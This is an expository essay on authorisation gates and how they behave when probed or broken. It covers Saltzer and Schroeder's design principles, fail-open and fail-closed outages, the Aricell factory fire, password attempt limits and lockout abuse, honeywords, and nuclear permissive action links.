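# Authorisation gates on AI systems and robots, and how they should fail when probed

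## Access control and what it means to fail safely

Access control is the part of computer security that deals with who may use what. Bank websites, phones and laboratory doors with card readers depend on it, as does an AI company that sells a model to some customers and withholds it from others. An authorisation gate is the point where something, usually software but sometimes a lock or a person, checks a request and then allows it, refuses it or allows a reduced version of it.

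The hard choices in designing an authorisation gate are about what it should do when someone without permission keeps trying to get through, which is known as probing, and when the gate itself breaks. A gate can work perfectly for its ordinary users for years and still handle either situation badly.

Suppose a robot moves pallets around a warehouse. The supervisor may send it anywhere, raise its speed limit and choose which workers can use it. A worker may call it to a loading bay and tell it where to put a pallet down. Then a stranger walks in through the open loading door and tells it to come over.

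### Who is asking, and what they may do

The robot's software has two separate jobs before it acts on any of these orders. Authentication is establishing who or what is making a request, and authorisation is deciding whether that requester may do what they ask. A credential is what a person presents to be recognised, such as a password, key or badge.

Authentication and authorisation can easily have different outcomes. If a worker scans a genuine badge and asks for a higher speed limit, the system authenticates the worker and correctly refuses the request. If a stranger scans a supervisor's badge picked up from a canteen table, the system wrongly authenticates the stranger as the supervisor, then correctly applies the supervisor's permissions to each request.

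Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, offered a picture of all this that still works: a wall around each thing worth protecting, a door in the wall, and a guard at the door who demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor has. The guard might hold a list of authorised people, like a shop clerk with a list of credit customers. Or he might hold no names at all and admit anyone with the right ticket, as a lock admits anyone with the right key. Computer scientists call such a ticket a capability, meaning an unforgeable token that carries a permission with it. (Writers on AI mostly use the same word for something a model is able to do, which is a different idea.)

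A list takes time to search on every visit, but it ties each request to a person. Checking a ticket takes one quick comparison, but somebody has to stop people forging or lending tickets. The guard also can't check how the holder got a ticket, so it can be hard to establish afterwards who was responsible. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that most real systems use both, with a list checked at login and temporary tickets after that. In the warehouse, the supervisor could log in at eight, and a server that finds her on its list could issue a token that the robot will accept until six.

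Suppose the firm dismisses her at noon. If her token stays valid until six, a former employee can command the robot all afternoon. If the firm revokes it immediately, the robot may lose its authorisation halfway through a job. The 1975 paper describes the same dilemma for a file whose owner withdraws permission while someone is reading it, and concludes that changes of permission are a severe complication in every kind of system.

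Setting permissions individually for two hundred staff is tedious, so organisations group them into named roles that match jobs. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings. A boarding agent can also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline might deny reservation agents that permission so that when the police ask for a passenger list, the request reaches the right level of management.

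With roles, though, it's easy to miss some of the ways a person can gain access. To find out whether a man called O'Hara can read a certain file, the paper points out, one has to check the file's permissions, whether O'Hara can change them, and whether he can change who may change them. Similarly, a worker who isn't allowed to raise the robot's speed limit can still do so if he can add himself to the list of supervisors.

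### The principles of 1975

When Saltzer and Schroeder were writing, testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems and had succeeded every time. No one had a method for building a large system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from experience. They described these as warnings more than absolute rules. Six of the principles matter most for gates.

They called one of the six "fail-safe defaults". A plainer name is default deny, meaning that the gate refuses access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer had already put it first in a shorter list drawn from Multics, an early time-sharing computer system. Its advantage is that a mistake in the rules tends to cause a wrong refusal rather than a wrong admission. If the warehouse lists the people the robot should obey and someone misspells the supervisor's name, the robot ignores her, she calls the IT desk,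 and the error is soon fixed. If the robot instead obeys everyone except people on a blocked list, a misspelled name can make it obey a man it should have refused, and nobody reports the error. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides on the 1975 paper, notes that people whom a system wrongly refuses report it quickly, while intruders whom it wrongly admits tend not to.

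A second reason is that people will forget about some things in any large system, and it is better for a forgotten thing to be locked. The slides add a third reason, which bears directly on probing. Most things in a computer have more than one name. Two early web servers, for example, had holes that let a visitor reach a blocked folder by spelling its path differently. A list of blocked names has to cover every spelling, but a list of permitted names doesn't, because the gate refuses anything not on it.

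I find this argument hard to fault, but it assumes that the refused person can complain, that somebody will listen, and that the wait does no serious harm.

Default deny gives little protection if requests can bypass the gate, so the next principle is complete mediation, which means the system checks every request for every protected thing. Saltzer and Schroeder included requests made during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and they distrusted schemes that save time by reusing an earlier answer. In the warehouse, the maintenance socket on the robot's back needs the same check as the radio link. Complete mediation is hard to achieve. According to *Design Principles*, an early version of the Java programming language relied on about 70 separate calls to its security check, and forgetting one would have left the access control wide open.

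Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, thinks complete mediation is sensible but obsolete, because modern networks divide decisions among firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products, and no single point has enough information to make them all. That seems right for a company network, but less obviously so for a gate in front of one robot, where somebody can at least list the routes to it.

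Least privilege means that each user or program holds only the permissions its task needs. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or a theft, since a worker's stolen badge can be used only to move pallets. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer people and programs could have caused the trouble. Separation of privilege requires two keys, held by different people, for the things that matter most. Bank deposit boxes work this way, and the paper also gives the example of firing a nuclear weapon. The warehouse might require both the supervisor and a safety officer to agree before anyone switches off the robot's collision sensor.

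Open design is the principle that a gate's security should depend on keys and passwords, which are easier to guard and can be changed, rather than on attackers not knowing how the gate works. If the robot obeys anyone who knows an unlisted radio channel, the warehouse has no gate, because the channel will become known. Publishing a design doesn't make it good. *Design Principles* mentions a firewall whose source code was open for years before anybody looked at it.

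The last principle, economy of mechanism, is to keep the gate small and simple. This makes it easier to check the design line by line, which is necessary because ordinary use never reveals the improper ways in. The mail program sendmail, for example, once had a debugging mode behind a password. To start faster, the program saved part of its memory and reloaded it later, and the saved part included the switch that turned the debugging mode on but left out the password. The password worked when the developers tested it, but in production anyone could get into the debugging mode. Smith reports that simplicity has fared badly since 1975 because there is no market for it.

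### Counting the cost of an attack

Two further ideas came from people who design safes and fences, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought they applied to computers only imperfectly.

The first is work factor, the effort needed to get past a mechanism compared with the attacker's resources. It can sometimes be calculated. A password of four letters has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities, which might be enough against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in under half a second. Attackers often look for a programming error or wait for the hardware to fail instead of guessing, and nobody can predict with much confidence how long that will take.

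Compromise recording ensures that if a break-in succeeds, somebody finds out. The paper's example is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get the documents, but only by wrecking the cabinet, which the owner will notice. Computers lack this property because an intruder can often repair the damage and alter the log.

Smith reports that most analysts now embrace both ideas, and that logging has become an essential part of any secure system. He still concedes that the effort of guessing a key is hard to compare with that of finding a vulnerable server, so the original doubt survives in that form. This matters for probing because a limit on failed attempts makes guessing much slower but doesn't protect against a flaw that an attacker can exploit on the first try.

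### Three meanings of "fail-safe"

Engineers use "fail-safe" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

In the 1975 paper, failing safely means default deny. If a stranger gives a robot an order and no rule covers him, the robot stays where it is, even though nothing has broken.

A gate fails closed if it refuses requests when it has broken or can't decide. If a robot loses its connection to the server that holds the permission list, it can refuse all orders until the connection returns (fail closed) or accept them all (fail open). Both options have drawbacks. On 12 June 2025 a fault hit Service Control, the Google system that handles authorisation, policy and quotas for every request to Google's programming interfaces (ThousandEyes, *Google Cloud Outage Analysis*, 2025). According to Google's own report, quoted in Willison (2025),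 the company had added a new quota check two weeks earlier without proper error handling. When a policy with blank fields arrived, the software crashed repeatedly as it restarted, so in effect the gate failed closed. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* lists OpenAI and Shopify among the companies affected.

In its report, which the software firm Ventrata reproduced on its status page, Google promised to rebuild Service Control so that it instead "fails open" and keeps serving requests when a check fails. That seems sensible for a quota, since the worst outcome is that some customers use more than their share, but it would be reckless for the check on who is making the request. Designers have to decide how each check should fail, and it is much better to decide in advance than to find out during a crash. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a great many websites,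 found out during a crash that November. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained in a passage that Willison (2025) also quotes that an oversized file for the company's bot-detection software had exceeded a built-in limit and brought the software down. The failure turned people away, and Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) puts its length at about two hours and ten minutes.

A safe state is the condition a machine should enter when something goes wrong so that nobody gets hurt, and it has little to do with permission. If the robot's collision sensor fails, the robot should probably brake and hold its load. The safe state isn't always "off", since cutting the power on a ramp might let the pallet roll.

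Access control and safety can conflict. If a robot is blocking a fire exit when its connection drops, and it fails closed, it rejects every order, including an order to move.

### A locked door in a fire

Locksmiths have dealt with this conflict for longer than programmers have. In their terms, a "fail safe" electric lock opens when the power goes out, while a "fail secure" lock stays shut. A computer engineer would say that the fail safe lock fails open, which is nearly the reverse of what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by "fail-safe".

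NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin for the buildings of the US National Institutes of Health, recommends fail secure for most doors, and for animal research and biocontainment areas in particular. The terms describe whether a door is locked from the outside when the power fails. Most fail-secure locks let people out whether or not there is power, as Locksmith Ledger's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure* also explains. This works because entering and leaving are different requests that carry different risks. But NIH allows exceptions for some high-security doors, which can stay locked from the inside too until someone scans a credential.

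On 24 June 2024 a lithium battery exploded at the Aricell factory in Hwaseong, South Korea, and the fire killed 23 people. Kim (2025) reports an advisory committee's findings a year later in the newspaper *Kyunghyang Shinmun*. On that floor, 3 of the 20 regular employees died, compared with 20 of the 23 non-regular workers, most of whom were migrants. Flames had cut off most of the exits. The only one left could be opened only with an ID card or a fingerprint, and the day labourers reportedly weren't authorised to open it.

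The lock doesn't fully explain the deaths, and some of the victims might have died even if every lock in the building had been open. Kim reports that most of those workers didn't know the door existed, and Michigan Public (2024) carried an account of many running towards a side of the building with no exit. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Employment and Police Hold Joint Briefing on Investigation Results* (2024) reports that the official investigation found that the route to the exit led through three doors, some of which opened the wrong way, and that the company had given no evacuation training. All the victims died about 20 metres short of the exit door.

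Still, if the reports about access rights are right, that lock could have been deadly without malfunctioning. It would have refused people whom no rule admitted, which is how default deny is meant to work. The best argument for default deny, that a wrongly refused person will complain and somebody will fix the rule, doesn't apply when that person has only 37 seconds to get out, the time the investigators estimated.

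So it isn't enough to ask of a gate whether it keeps strangers out. Four questions get at the rest, and they apply to a login page or a nuclear weapon as readily as to a robot:

1. What does the gate check? It may be a badge, a password, a verified identity or the wording of the request itself.
2. How does it count attempts? Some gates slow down or lock after a few failures. Others treat the thousandth try exactly like the first.
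3. What does a refused user get back? It could be an error message, silence or a weaker version of the service, and any of these may help the next attempt.
4. What does refusal cost legitimate users? Part of the cost is false positives, the legitimate requests that the gate blocks. Another part is what people do about them: *Design Principles* warns that staff who find a firewall too strict will plug in a modem and dial in from home.

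## Login passwords: limiting guesses without locking out the owner

A login page checks whether the person typing knows the password, and it usually has little other evidence of who they are. An owner who has forgotten her password therefore looks much like a stranger guessing it. Any rule that stops the stranger after a few wrong tries will sometimes stop the owner too.

### The arithmetic of guessing

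Suppose the secret is a six-digit code that a computer picked at random. There are 10⁶ = 1,000,000 possible codes, all equally likely, so *k* different guesses succeed with probability *k*/1,000,000. Ten guesses have a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding.

The same code is weak if guesses are unlimited. At one guess a second, an attacker can try every code in about 11.6 days, and on average will find the right one in about 5.8. So a short code is only worth having with an attempt limit, a cap on failed tries after which the gate slows down, locks, or disables what it protects.

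A limit on each account protects the site as a whole less well than it protects any one account. An attacker who doesn't care whose account he gets into can make ten guesses on each of a million accounts. If each guess has a one-in-a-million chance, he should expect to open 1,000,000 × 10/1,000,000 = 10 of them. No account shows more than ten failures, so the site also has to count failures across all its accounts to notice him.

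Codes that people choose themselves are much easier to guess than random ones. In *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed*, Markert, Bailey and colleagues (2020) asked 1,220 people to choose a code for unlocking a phone, then simulated an attacker who tries the most popular codes first. Ten guesses opened 4.6% of the four-digit codes and 6.5% of the six-digit ones. If the codes had been random, the figures would have been 0.1% and 0.001%. The two extra digits made no measurable difference to security (the gap between 4.6% and 6.5% could be chance). One explanation the researchers offer is that people know plenty of four-digit numbers, such as birthdays and years, but fall back on codes like 123456 when they need six digits. At 6.5%, ten guesses on each of a million accounts would open about 65,000 of them.

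PINs in leaked data appear even easier to guess. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation analysed codes from past breaches and found that about one person in ten used the same four-digit PIN, and that five guesses would succeed one time in eight, according to FlowingData's *using the same four digit pin as others* (2025). The most common PIN was 1234, and NBC New York adds that 30 of the top 50 began with 19 or 20, probably because they were birth years. These figures may overstate the danger for phones, since Markert and colleagues found that codes extracted from leaked passwords were weaker than the ones their participants chose. But those participants were mostly young Americans who knew they were in a study, so the study's figures are also rough.

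Forbidding popular codes helps little unless the list is long. Apple's phones warned against 274 four-digit codes, but a hundred guesses still opened 11% to 15% of codes, compared with 17% without a list. A list ten times longer cut that to 1%, but people then needed about three attempts and 25 seconds to choose an acceptable code, instead of one attempt and 8 seconds. Researchers who tested these lists recommend blocking about a tenth of all codes. A site can't rely on keeping its list secret, because the same researchers extracted Apple's in about nine hours with a tiny computer and a camera. They could do this because the phone didn't limit attempts during setup.

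### When a thief has the password file

An attempt limit only restricts guesses made through the login gate. A careful site stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. When somebody logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file of hashes can hash guesses and compare them on his own machine, where the site's attempt limit doesn't apply.

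NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to the login rules of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts the speed of such attackers at many billions of hashes a second. It depends heavily on the function. In a benchmark posted on the website of hashcat, a password-cracking program, one high-end graphics card tested 215.8 billion guesses a second against MD5, an old and fast function. Against bcrypt, which is slow on purpose, a forum user, maxdha (2025), in *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds*, got only about 9,900 a second from each card of the same model. At those speeds, one card would need the following times to try every possibility:

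| Random secret | MD5 | bcrypt |
|---|---|---|
| 6 digits | 5 millionths of a second | under 2 minutes |
| 8 lower-case letters | 1 second | 8 months |
| 15 lower-case letters | about 250 years | about 5 billion years |

A thief can buy more graphics cards, and most people don't pick letters at random, so real passwords are cracked sooner. A six-digit code has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being guessed in ten tries at the login, but a thief who has stolen the password file can crack it in under two minutes, even with a good hash.

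Sites can also mix a random value, called a salt, into each password before hashing it, so that two people with the same password get different hashes and the thief has to attack each one separately. They can then add a step that uses a secret key kept somewhere other than the file, which makes guessing impractical as long as the key stays secret. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires the salt and recommends the key.

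### The current American rules

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (volume SP 800-63B-4, 2025) allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts with any one credential on an account. After that, the site must disable the credential, and the owner must register it again before using it. Agencies may set a lower limit. NIST says it chose 100 to balance the risk of a lucky guess against the trouble of recovering an account. An attacker with 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

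The limit counts consecutive failures, and NIST recommends that a successful login reset the count, which keeps an owner's occasional typos from adding up to a lockout. But if the owner logs in every morning, an attacker can make up to 99 new guesses a day without reaching the limit. Over a year that comes to about 36,000 guesses, or a 3.6% chance of finding a random six-digit code. This is a good reason to slow guesses down well before the hundredth.

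The guidelines permit such delays and suggest waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour as the account approaches its limit. A site may also ask for proof that the visitor isn't a program, or check whether the network address, location, timing and browser look normal for that user. With one-time codes sent to a phone, asking for a new code must not reset the count. Otherwise an attacker could fail 99 times, request another code and keep guessing indefinitely.

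Some services send a login request to the owner's phone for her to approve, and they need to count these requests rather than wrong guesses. Attackers have sent so many that a tired owner approves one to make them stop. NIST no longer accepts logins in which the owner only compares two codes and taps "approve", and it advises services to limit how many notifications they send.

A password must now have at least 15 characters if it is the only login factor, or 8 if the login also needs a second factor. Sites must not demand a mixture of capitals, digits and symbols, because people meet such demands predictably. NIST points out that someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to choose "Password1!". Sites also must not make people change passwords on a schedule, but they must force a change if there is evidence that somebody has stolen the password. They must check new passwords against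 a list of common and previously leaked ones, and reject any match. The list only needs to cover what an attacker is likely to try before reaching the attempt limit, so a site that allows 100 failures needs a longer list than one that allows 10.

The rules differ for a PIN that a device checks locally, such as the one that unlocks a security key. It can be as short as four characters, although NIST recommends six, but the device must stop accepting attempts after ten consecutive failures, and the owner must then use a different credential. A shorter code is tolerable because the attacker needs to have the device. The device must therefore protect its count of failures from tampering, and some devices can't store it securely. For these, NIST describes an alternative in which a device that receives the wrong PIN sends a wrong answer to the server, which rejects it and keeps the count itself.

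*AdaptAuth* (2025) cites an older survey by Bonneau and Preibusch in which 126 of 150 sites still let a user log in after 100 failed attempts.

### Delay, lock or erase

Growing delays are the mildest response, and an owner who remembers her code on the third try never notices them. On the iPhones of 2020, as Markert and colleagues describe them, the first five guesses had no delay, the sixth required a one-minute wait, and reaching the tenth took 1 hour 36 minutes in total. An attacker could guess 3.5% of four-digit codes in the first minute, but only about one percentage point more in the next hour and a half. Android phones of the time were more lenient. They allowed a hundred guesses in under eleven hours, and an attacker could guess 13.6% of codes in the same hour and a half.

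Temporary lockout refuses everyone for a fixed period, then allows attempts again. It works very well for random codes. With a 24-hour lock after three failures, which *AdaptAuth* mentions, searching a million codes would take about 900 years. Lockout works badly for codes that people choose, because an attacker with three tries a day can make a hundred guesses in about a month, and a hundred guesses opened 13.3% of the six-digit codes in the phone study.

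Permanent lockout ends the slow guessing, but somebody has to let the owner back in. *CompChall* (2011) estimates that if each user locks an account once every five years, support costs at least $5 per user per year, or $5 million a year for a site with a million users. The help desk is also a second gate, and an attacker will call it if it asks only for a date of birth.

The most extreme response to repeated wrong guesses is to erase the protected data. After ten wrong codes, the iPhones in the 2020 study disabled themselves until somebody reset them, and a reset wipes the phone. Erasing makes sense if leaking the data would be worse than losing it and the owner has a backup. It would be a terrible rule for the only copy of a company's financial records. Some nuclear weapon locks similarly disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

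All four responses work only if the attacker has to use the real gate. If he could copy a phone's storage, he could guess on another computer and ignore the delays, the lock and the threat of erasure. The phones in the study therefore tied the encryption key to tamper-resistant hardware, which also kept the delays running through a restart. Companies sell tools that exploit flaws to get around this protection, but the study left them out.

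### Lockout as a weapon

If a site locks an account after too many failed logins, anyone who knows the username can lock out its owner by entering wrong passwords. According to *CompChall*, Yahoo reported that bidders in its auctions did this to their rivals. A bidder who can't log in for the last ten minutes can lose the auction, even if the site restores the account afterwards.

If three failures lock an account for a day, an attacker can lock a million accounts with three million wrong passwords. At a thousand attempts a second, this takes 50 minutes, and the attacker can repeat it the next day.

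Owners also lock themselves out. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) cites an experiment by Brostoff and Sasse in which a three-strike rule unfairly locked out 31% of users. Raising the limit to ten, one of the options that *DALock* (2020) considers, spares many of these users but gives guessers a few more chances. It does almost nothing to prevent someone from locking the owner out deliberately, since they can enter ten wrong passwords instead of three.

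The underlying problem is that the site counts each failure against an account chosen by the person guessing. If the site instead counts failures against the network address they come from, an attacker with a botnet, a collection of hijacked computers, can send each guess from a different address and even mimic the owner's usual pattern, as *DALock* points out. Honest users, meanwhile, can look unusual because they travel and log in from new devices at odd hours. A site can treat a familiar device as a good sign and count its failures separately, but this gives less protection to an owner who has just bought a new phone.

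Longer passwords help. If a password is hard to guess, the site can allow many wrong attempts, so the owner's mistakes won't cause a lockout. A test for bots makes mass lockouts harder, but it won't stop a bidder from locking out a rival by hand. Delays end by themselves, but the owner has to wait through them too, and the attacker can trigger them again.

*DALock* weighs each wrong guess by how popular that password is. Guessers try "Password1" and similar passwords, while an owner's typing errors are usually strings that nobody else would try, so the site can lock the account quickly after popular guesses and allow more typing errors. This seems a real improvement against ordinary guessing, but it's less useful against an attacker who knows the victim's birthday and tries it. It could even help a saboteur, who can lock the owner out sooner by deliberately typing the most popular passwords.

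The best protection is probably a second way to log in. NIST's cap disables only the credential being guessed, so an owner who has registered a security key as a separate way to log in can still use it after a stranger has used up her password attempts. She has to set up the key beforehand, and the site has one more login method to guard.

### What a refusal gives away

If a site shows "no such user" for one name and "wrong password" for another, a stranger with a million email addresses can find out which of them have accounts before he makes a serious guess at any password. If one address in fifty has an account, trying only those makes each later guess fifty times as likely to succeed. On some sites, such as a clinic's, whether a person has an account is itself private.

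A site should reply "the name or password is wrong" both when the name doesn't exist and when the password is wrong, and the reply should take the same time in both cases. A site that hashes the password only if it finds the name will answer faster for names that don't exist. A slow hash, which is the right choice against thieves who steal the stored hashes, makes the difference easier to measure. The usual fix is to hash the password anyway and compare it with a dummy entry.

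Lockouts can also reveal whether an account exists. If only real accounts lock after ten failures, an attacker can identify them by failing ten times, so the site needs to count failures for invented names as well. While an account is locked, the site should give the same reply to the right password as to a wrong one. Otherwise an attacker can keep guessing during the lockout, learn the password, and use it when the lock expires. Password-reset pages should also give the same reply whether or not an account exists, such as "If this address has an account, we have sent it a link." NIST forbids password hints that a visitor can see before logging in.

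A login error that doesn't say whether the username or the password was wrong can also hinder the owner. A woman who signed up years ago with an old work address may keep entering her correct password with a different address, and the error won't show her the mistake. For most sites the protection seems worth this inconvenience, but it hardly is if the sign-up page reveals to anyone that a username is taken. A related choice arises over how much an AI model should explain when it refuses a request, since rewording the request is also a form of guessing.

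### Decoy passwords

Attempt limits and careful error messages don't stop a thief who has cracked a stolen password file, because he types the right password the first time. Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, proposed a way to catch him when he logs in. The site stores several decoy passwords, called honeywords, next to each real one, and raises an alarm when somebody uses a decoy.

Say a user called Mara has the password copper-lantern-52. The site invents four decoys and stores the hashes of all five in this order:

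1. violet-anchor-19
2. silent-bridge-84
3. copper-lantern-52
4. winter-saddle-37
5. marble-orchard-60

The site keeps no record of which of Mara's five password hashes is real. A separate, well-protected computer, the honeychecker, stores only the number 3 beside her name. When Mara logs in, her password matches the third hash, and the site checks with the honeychecker that 3 is right for her. If she makes a typing error, the result will almost certainly match none of the hashes, and she gets an ordinary refusal with no alarm. A thief who has cracked all five hashes has to guess which password is real, and if the decoys are convincing, he has a four in five chance of setting off the alarm.

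Juels and Rivest recommend 20 words per account, which leaves the thief at most a 5% chance of picking the right one if he can't tell them apart. If he tries two accounts, his chance of getting into both unnoticed is 1 in 400. Even poor decoys are useful against a thief who wants many accounts. If he can spot the real password three times out of four, he has only about a 6% chance of getting into ten accounts without setting off an alarm.

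The site can then refuse the thief, lock the account until Mara chooses a new password, or let him into a fake system while administrators watch. It could also set a lower attempt limit for honeywords than for ordinary mistakes. If the account locks after five failures, a thief holding all 20 words has a 25% chance of entering the real password before the lock.

The honeychecker does little damage when it fails. An attacker who breaks in and steals its data gets a list of small numbers, and at worst the site is as secure as it was before it had honeywords. The honeychecker can also run as a silent alarm that plays no part in deciding who gets in. People can then still log in while it's broken, but nobody will be alerted to a thief until it's working again.

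Later researchers have mostly criticised the decoy passwords, or honeywords, for being too easy to spot. *Targeted Honeyword Generation with Language Models* (2022) stresses that honeywords are useful only if they are hard to tell from real passwords. According to *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025), random strings and simple typing errors often fail because attackers can train models on leaked passwords to pick out the fakes.

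*The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) raises a harder problem, which is that people use similar passwords on several sites. If the thief knows from another breach that Mara once used copper-lantern-51, the third entry on her list stands out. The site could hide it among similar decoys, such as copper-lantern-18 and copper-lantern-77. But then an outsider who knows her old password, and has stolen nothing from this site, can try different endings until he hits a decoy. With 19 decoys among a hundred possible two-digit endings, five different guesses have about a two-in-three chance of hitting at least one. If the site responds to an alarm by shutting the system down and making every user choose a new password, which is one of the responses Juels and Rivest list, the outsider could lock everybody out.

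## Nuclear weapon locks that disable the weapon after wrong codes

A permissive action link (PAL) is a code lock on a nuclear weapon. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official US Department of Defense handbook, defines it as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes PALs as supplements to administrative controls, such as guards and orders. After wrong codes, some PALs reportedly make the weapon useless to its owner as well as to a thief, whereas a login page would slow down or lock the account.

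Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has never held a security clearance, tried to work out how permissive action links (PALs) disable a weapon after wrong codes. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) describes the months he spent reading library books, laboratory reports and redacted government papers. He concluded that he still knew nothing definite about the mechanism. The public record is much clearer about why the locks exist and what they do from the outside.

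### Weapons on other countries' airfields

In the 1950s the United States feared a Soviet invasion of Western Europe but couldn't, for political reasons, keep a large enough army there to stop one, so it relied on nuclear weapons and placed many of them with its NATO allies. By law only the president could authorise their use, but physical control was sometimes weak. American inspectors found aircraft in Germany and Turkey ready to take off with live nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The details are hazy, but in the surviving account somebody asked the sentry in Germany what he would do if the pilot left without permission. He said he would shoot the pilot, and the physicist Harold Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

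The other worry was that Soviet troops might capture tactical weapons in the first days of a war, since the weapons had to be kept near the front to be useful. A desperate junior officer might also fire one without orders. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for the weapons in Europe.

American generals had opposed the locks because they resented the suggestion that the military couldn't be trusted and feared that a lock would make the weapons less reliable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. According to Bellovin, the generals came to accept the locks because they could then move tactical weapons close to the front without giving the Soviets a usable bomb. Even so, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974, and in 1981 about half of the locks were mechanical combination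 locks.

### From three digits to twelve

The earliest locks used three-digit codes. Later ones used four digits so that two people could each know half the code. This is the separation of privilege that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The table's entries for the later types follow Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997).

| Type | Code | Possible codes | Response to repeated wrong codes |
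|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 | 1,000 or 10,000 | none listed |
| A | 4 digits | 10,000 | none listed |
| B | 4 digits | 10,000 | later models lock until reset |
| C | 6 digits | 1 million | locks after a limited number |
| D | 6 digits, several valid codes | 1 million | locks after a limited number |
| F | 12 digits, several valid codes | 1 trillion | locks after a limited number |

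If each try takes ten seconds, a thief can try every code on a three-digit lock in under three hours and on a four-digit lock in about 28 hours. Locks like these could only delay a thief while others tried to recapture the weapon. Trying every six-digit code would take 116 days, but types C and D don't allow that many tries.

Neither Bellovin nor the Nuclear Weapon Archive explains the increase to twelve digits. One plausible reason is that types D and F accept several codes, some to unlock different groups of weapons and others for training or disabling the weapon. If 20 of the million six-digit codes do something and the lock allows ten guesses (both invented figures), a thief has a 1 in 5,000 chance of guessing one of them, twenty times the chance if only one code worked. With twelve digits and the same 20 codes, the chance falls to 1 in 5 billion.

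### What happens to the weapon

The sources differ on how drastic the response is. The Nuclear Weapon Archive mentions only a lockout. Bellovin writes that the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong codes. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver reported in their 1987 book *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* that weapons with type D and F locks disable themselves after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock, and must then go back to the plant for reassembly. So Bellovin's "permanently" seems to mean that nobody can re-enable the weapon in the field.

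The official handbook confirms part of this. Some weapons have an "active protection system", which detects unauthorised access to critical components and automatically damages or destroys them. Some have a separate "command disablement system", which a person has to trigger. The Department of Defense doesn't mention wrong codes in its description of PALs, so the claim that wrong codes disable a weapon rests on unofficial sources. Bellovin drew on Stein and Feaver's book, so the two are not independent sources.

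Stopping a thief from bypassing a weapon's lock was harder than stopping him from picking it. Designers had attached the first permissive action links (PALs) to the weapon's wiring, where a competent thief could wire around them. They then buried the locks deeper and gave some of them misleading markings, which could fool only someone without the manual. In 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory tried making the weapon unusable if anyone interfered with the lock, and by 1964 they had shown that this could work.

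Disabling the weapon makes sense when the attacker has it in his own workshop. An indestructible lock has to withstand every tool he can find for as long as he keeps trying, whereas a self-disabling weapon only has to detect him once, before he reaches anything vital. After that, more time and better tools won't help him much. Stein and Feaver reported a belief that even someone with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory couldn't detonate such a weapon without the code, though no outsider can check this. The thief still has the nuclear material, which is one reason American policy is to recover a stolen weapon immediately.

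A 1961 memo by Agnew describes a prototype with a coded receiver deep in the weapon that interrupted the arming circuits until it received the right signal. Bellovin suspects that later PALs also interrupt a vital electrical path, and that the first ones did so with rotors like those in wartime cipher machines. He also considered whether the weapon might encrypt the timing of its own detonation, but found no published evidence for it. He concluded that designers of ordinary computer security should find the one path that every use must take and block it.

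### A signal that need not be secret

A PAL is a security device that guards against unauthorised use, but nuclear weapons also need safety devices to guard against accidents. Plummer and Greenwood, in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, count 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion, but several exposed a weapon to conditions much like those of a real attack. In January 1961, for example, a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, two bombs fell out, and the parachute on one of them opened.

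Accidents can also send electricity to the wrong place, so a safety switch shouldn't close just because it receives power. Since the 1970s American designers have used a "unique signal", a pattern that indicates a person intends to arm the weapon and that a fire or broken cable is extremely unlikely to produce. Spray and Cooper (1993), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare it to a maze in which each step is a choice between two directions. One wrong step leads to a dead end with no way back, and the switch locks in its safe position. The signal is usually 24 steps, or 24 bits, long.

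The pattern is usually unclassified, because secrecy would add no protection against a fire, but it offers little protection against a thief who knows it. A human must enter the signal, and the weapon can't store it, because a fault could release any copy held in the equipment. Crews can't practise with the real pattern, since some part of the system might record it and replay it when a live weapon was connected. Spray and Cooper propose a different, very regular pattern for training.

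Choosing the pattern takes some care. If A and B are equally likely at each step, any particular pattern of 24 has a probability of 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. But broken equipment isn't a fair coin. Take a pattern of 23 As followed by one B, and a fault that produces A 23 times out of 24. The probability is now

(23/24)²³ × (1/24) ≈ 0.016,

or about 1 in 64. If the pattern has twelve of each letter, a bias towards either one makes it less likely, so the fair coin becomes the worst case.

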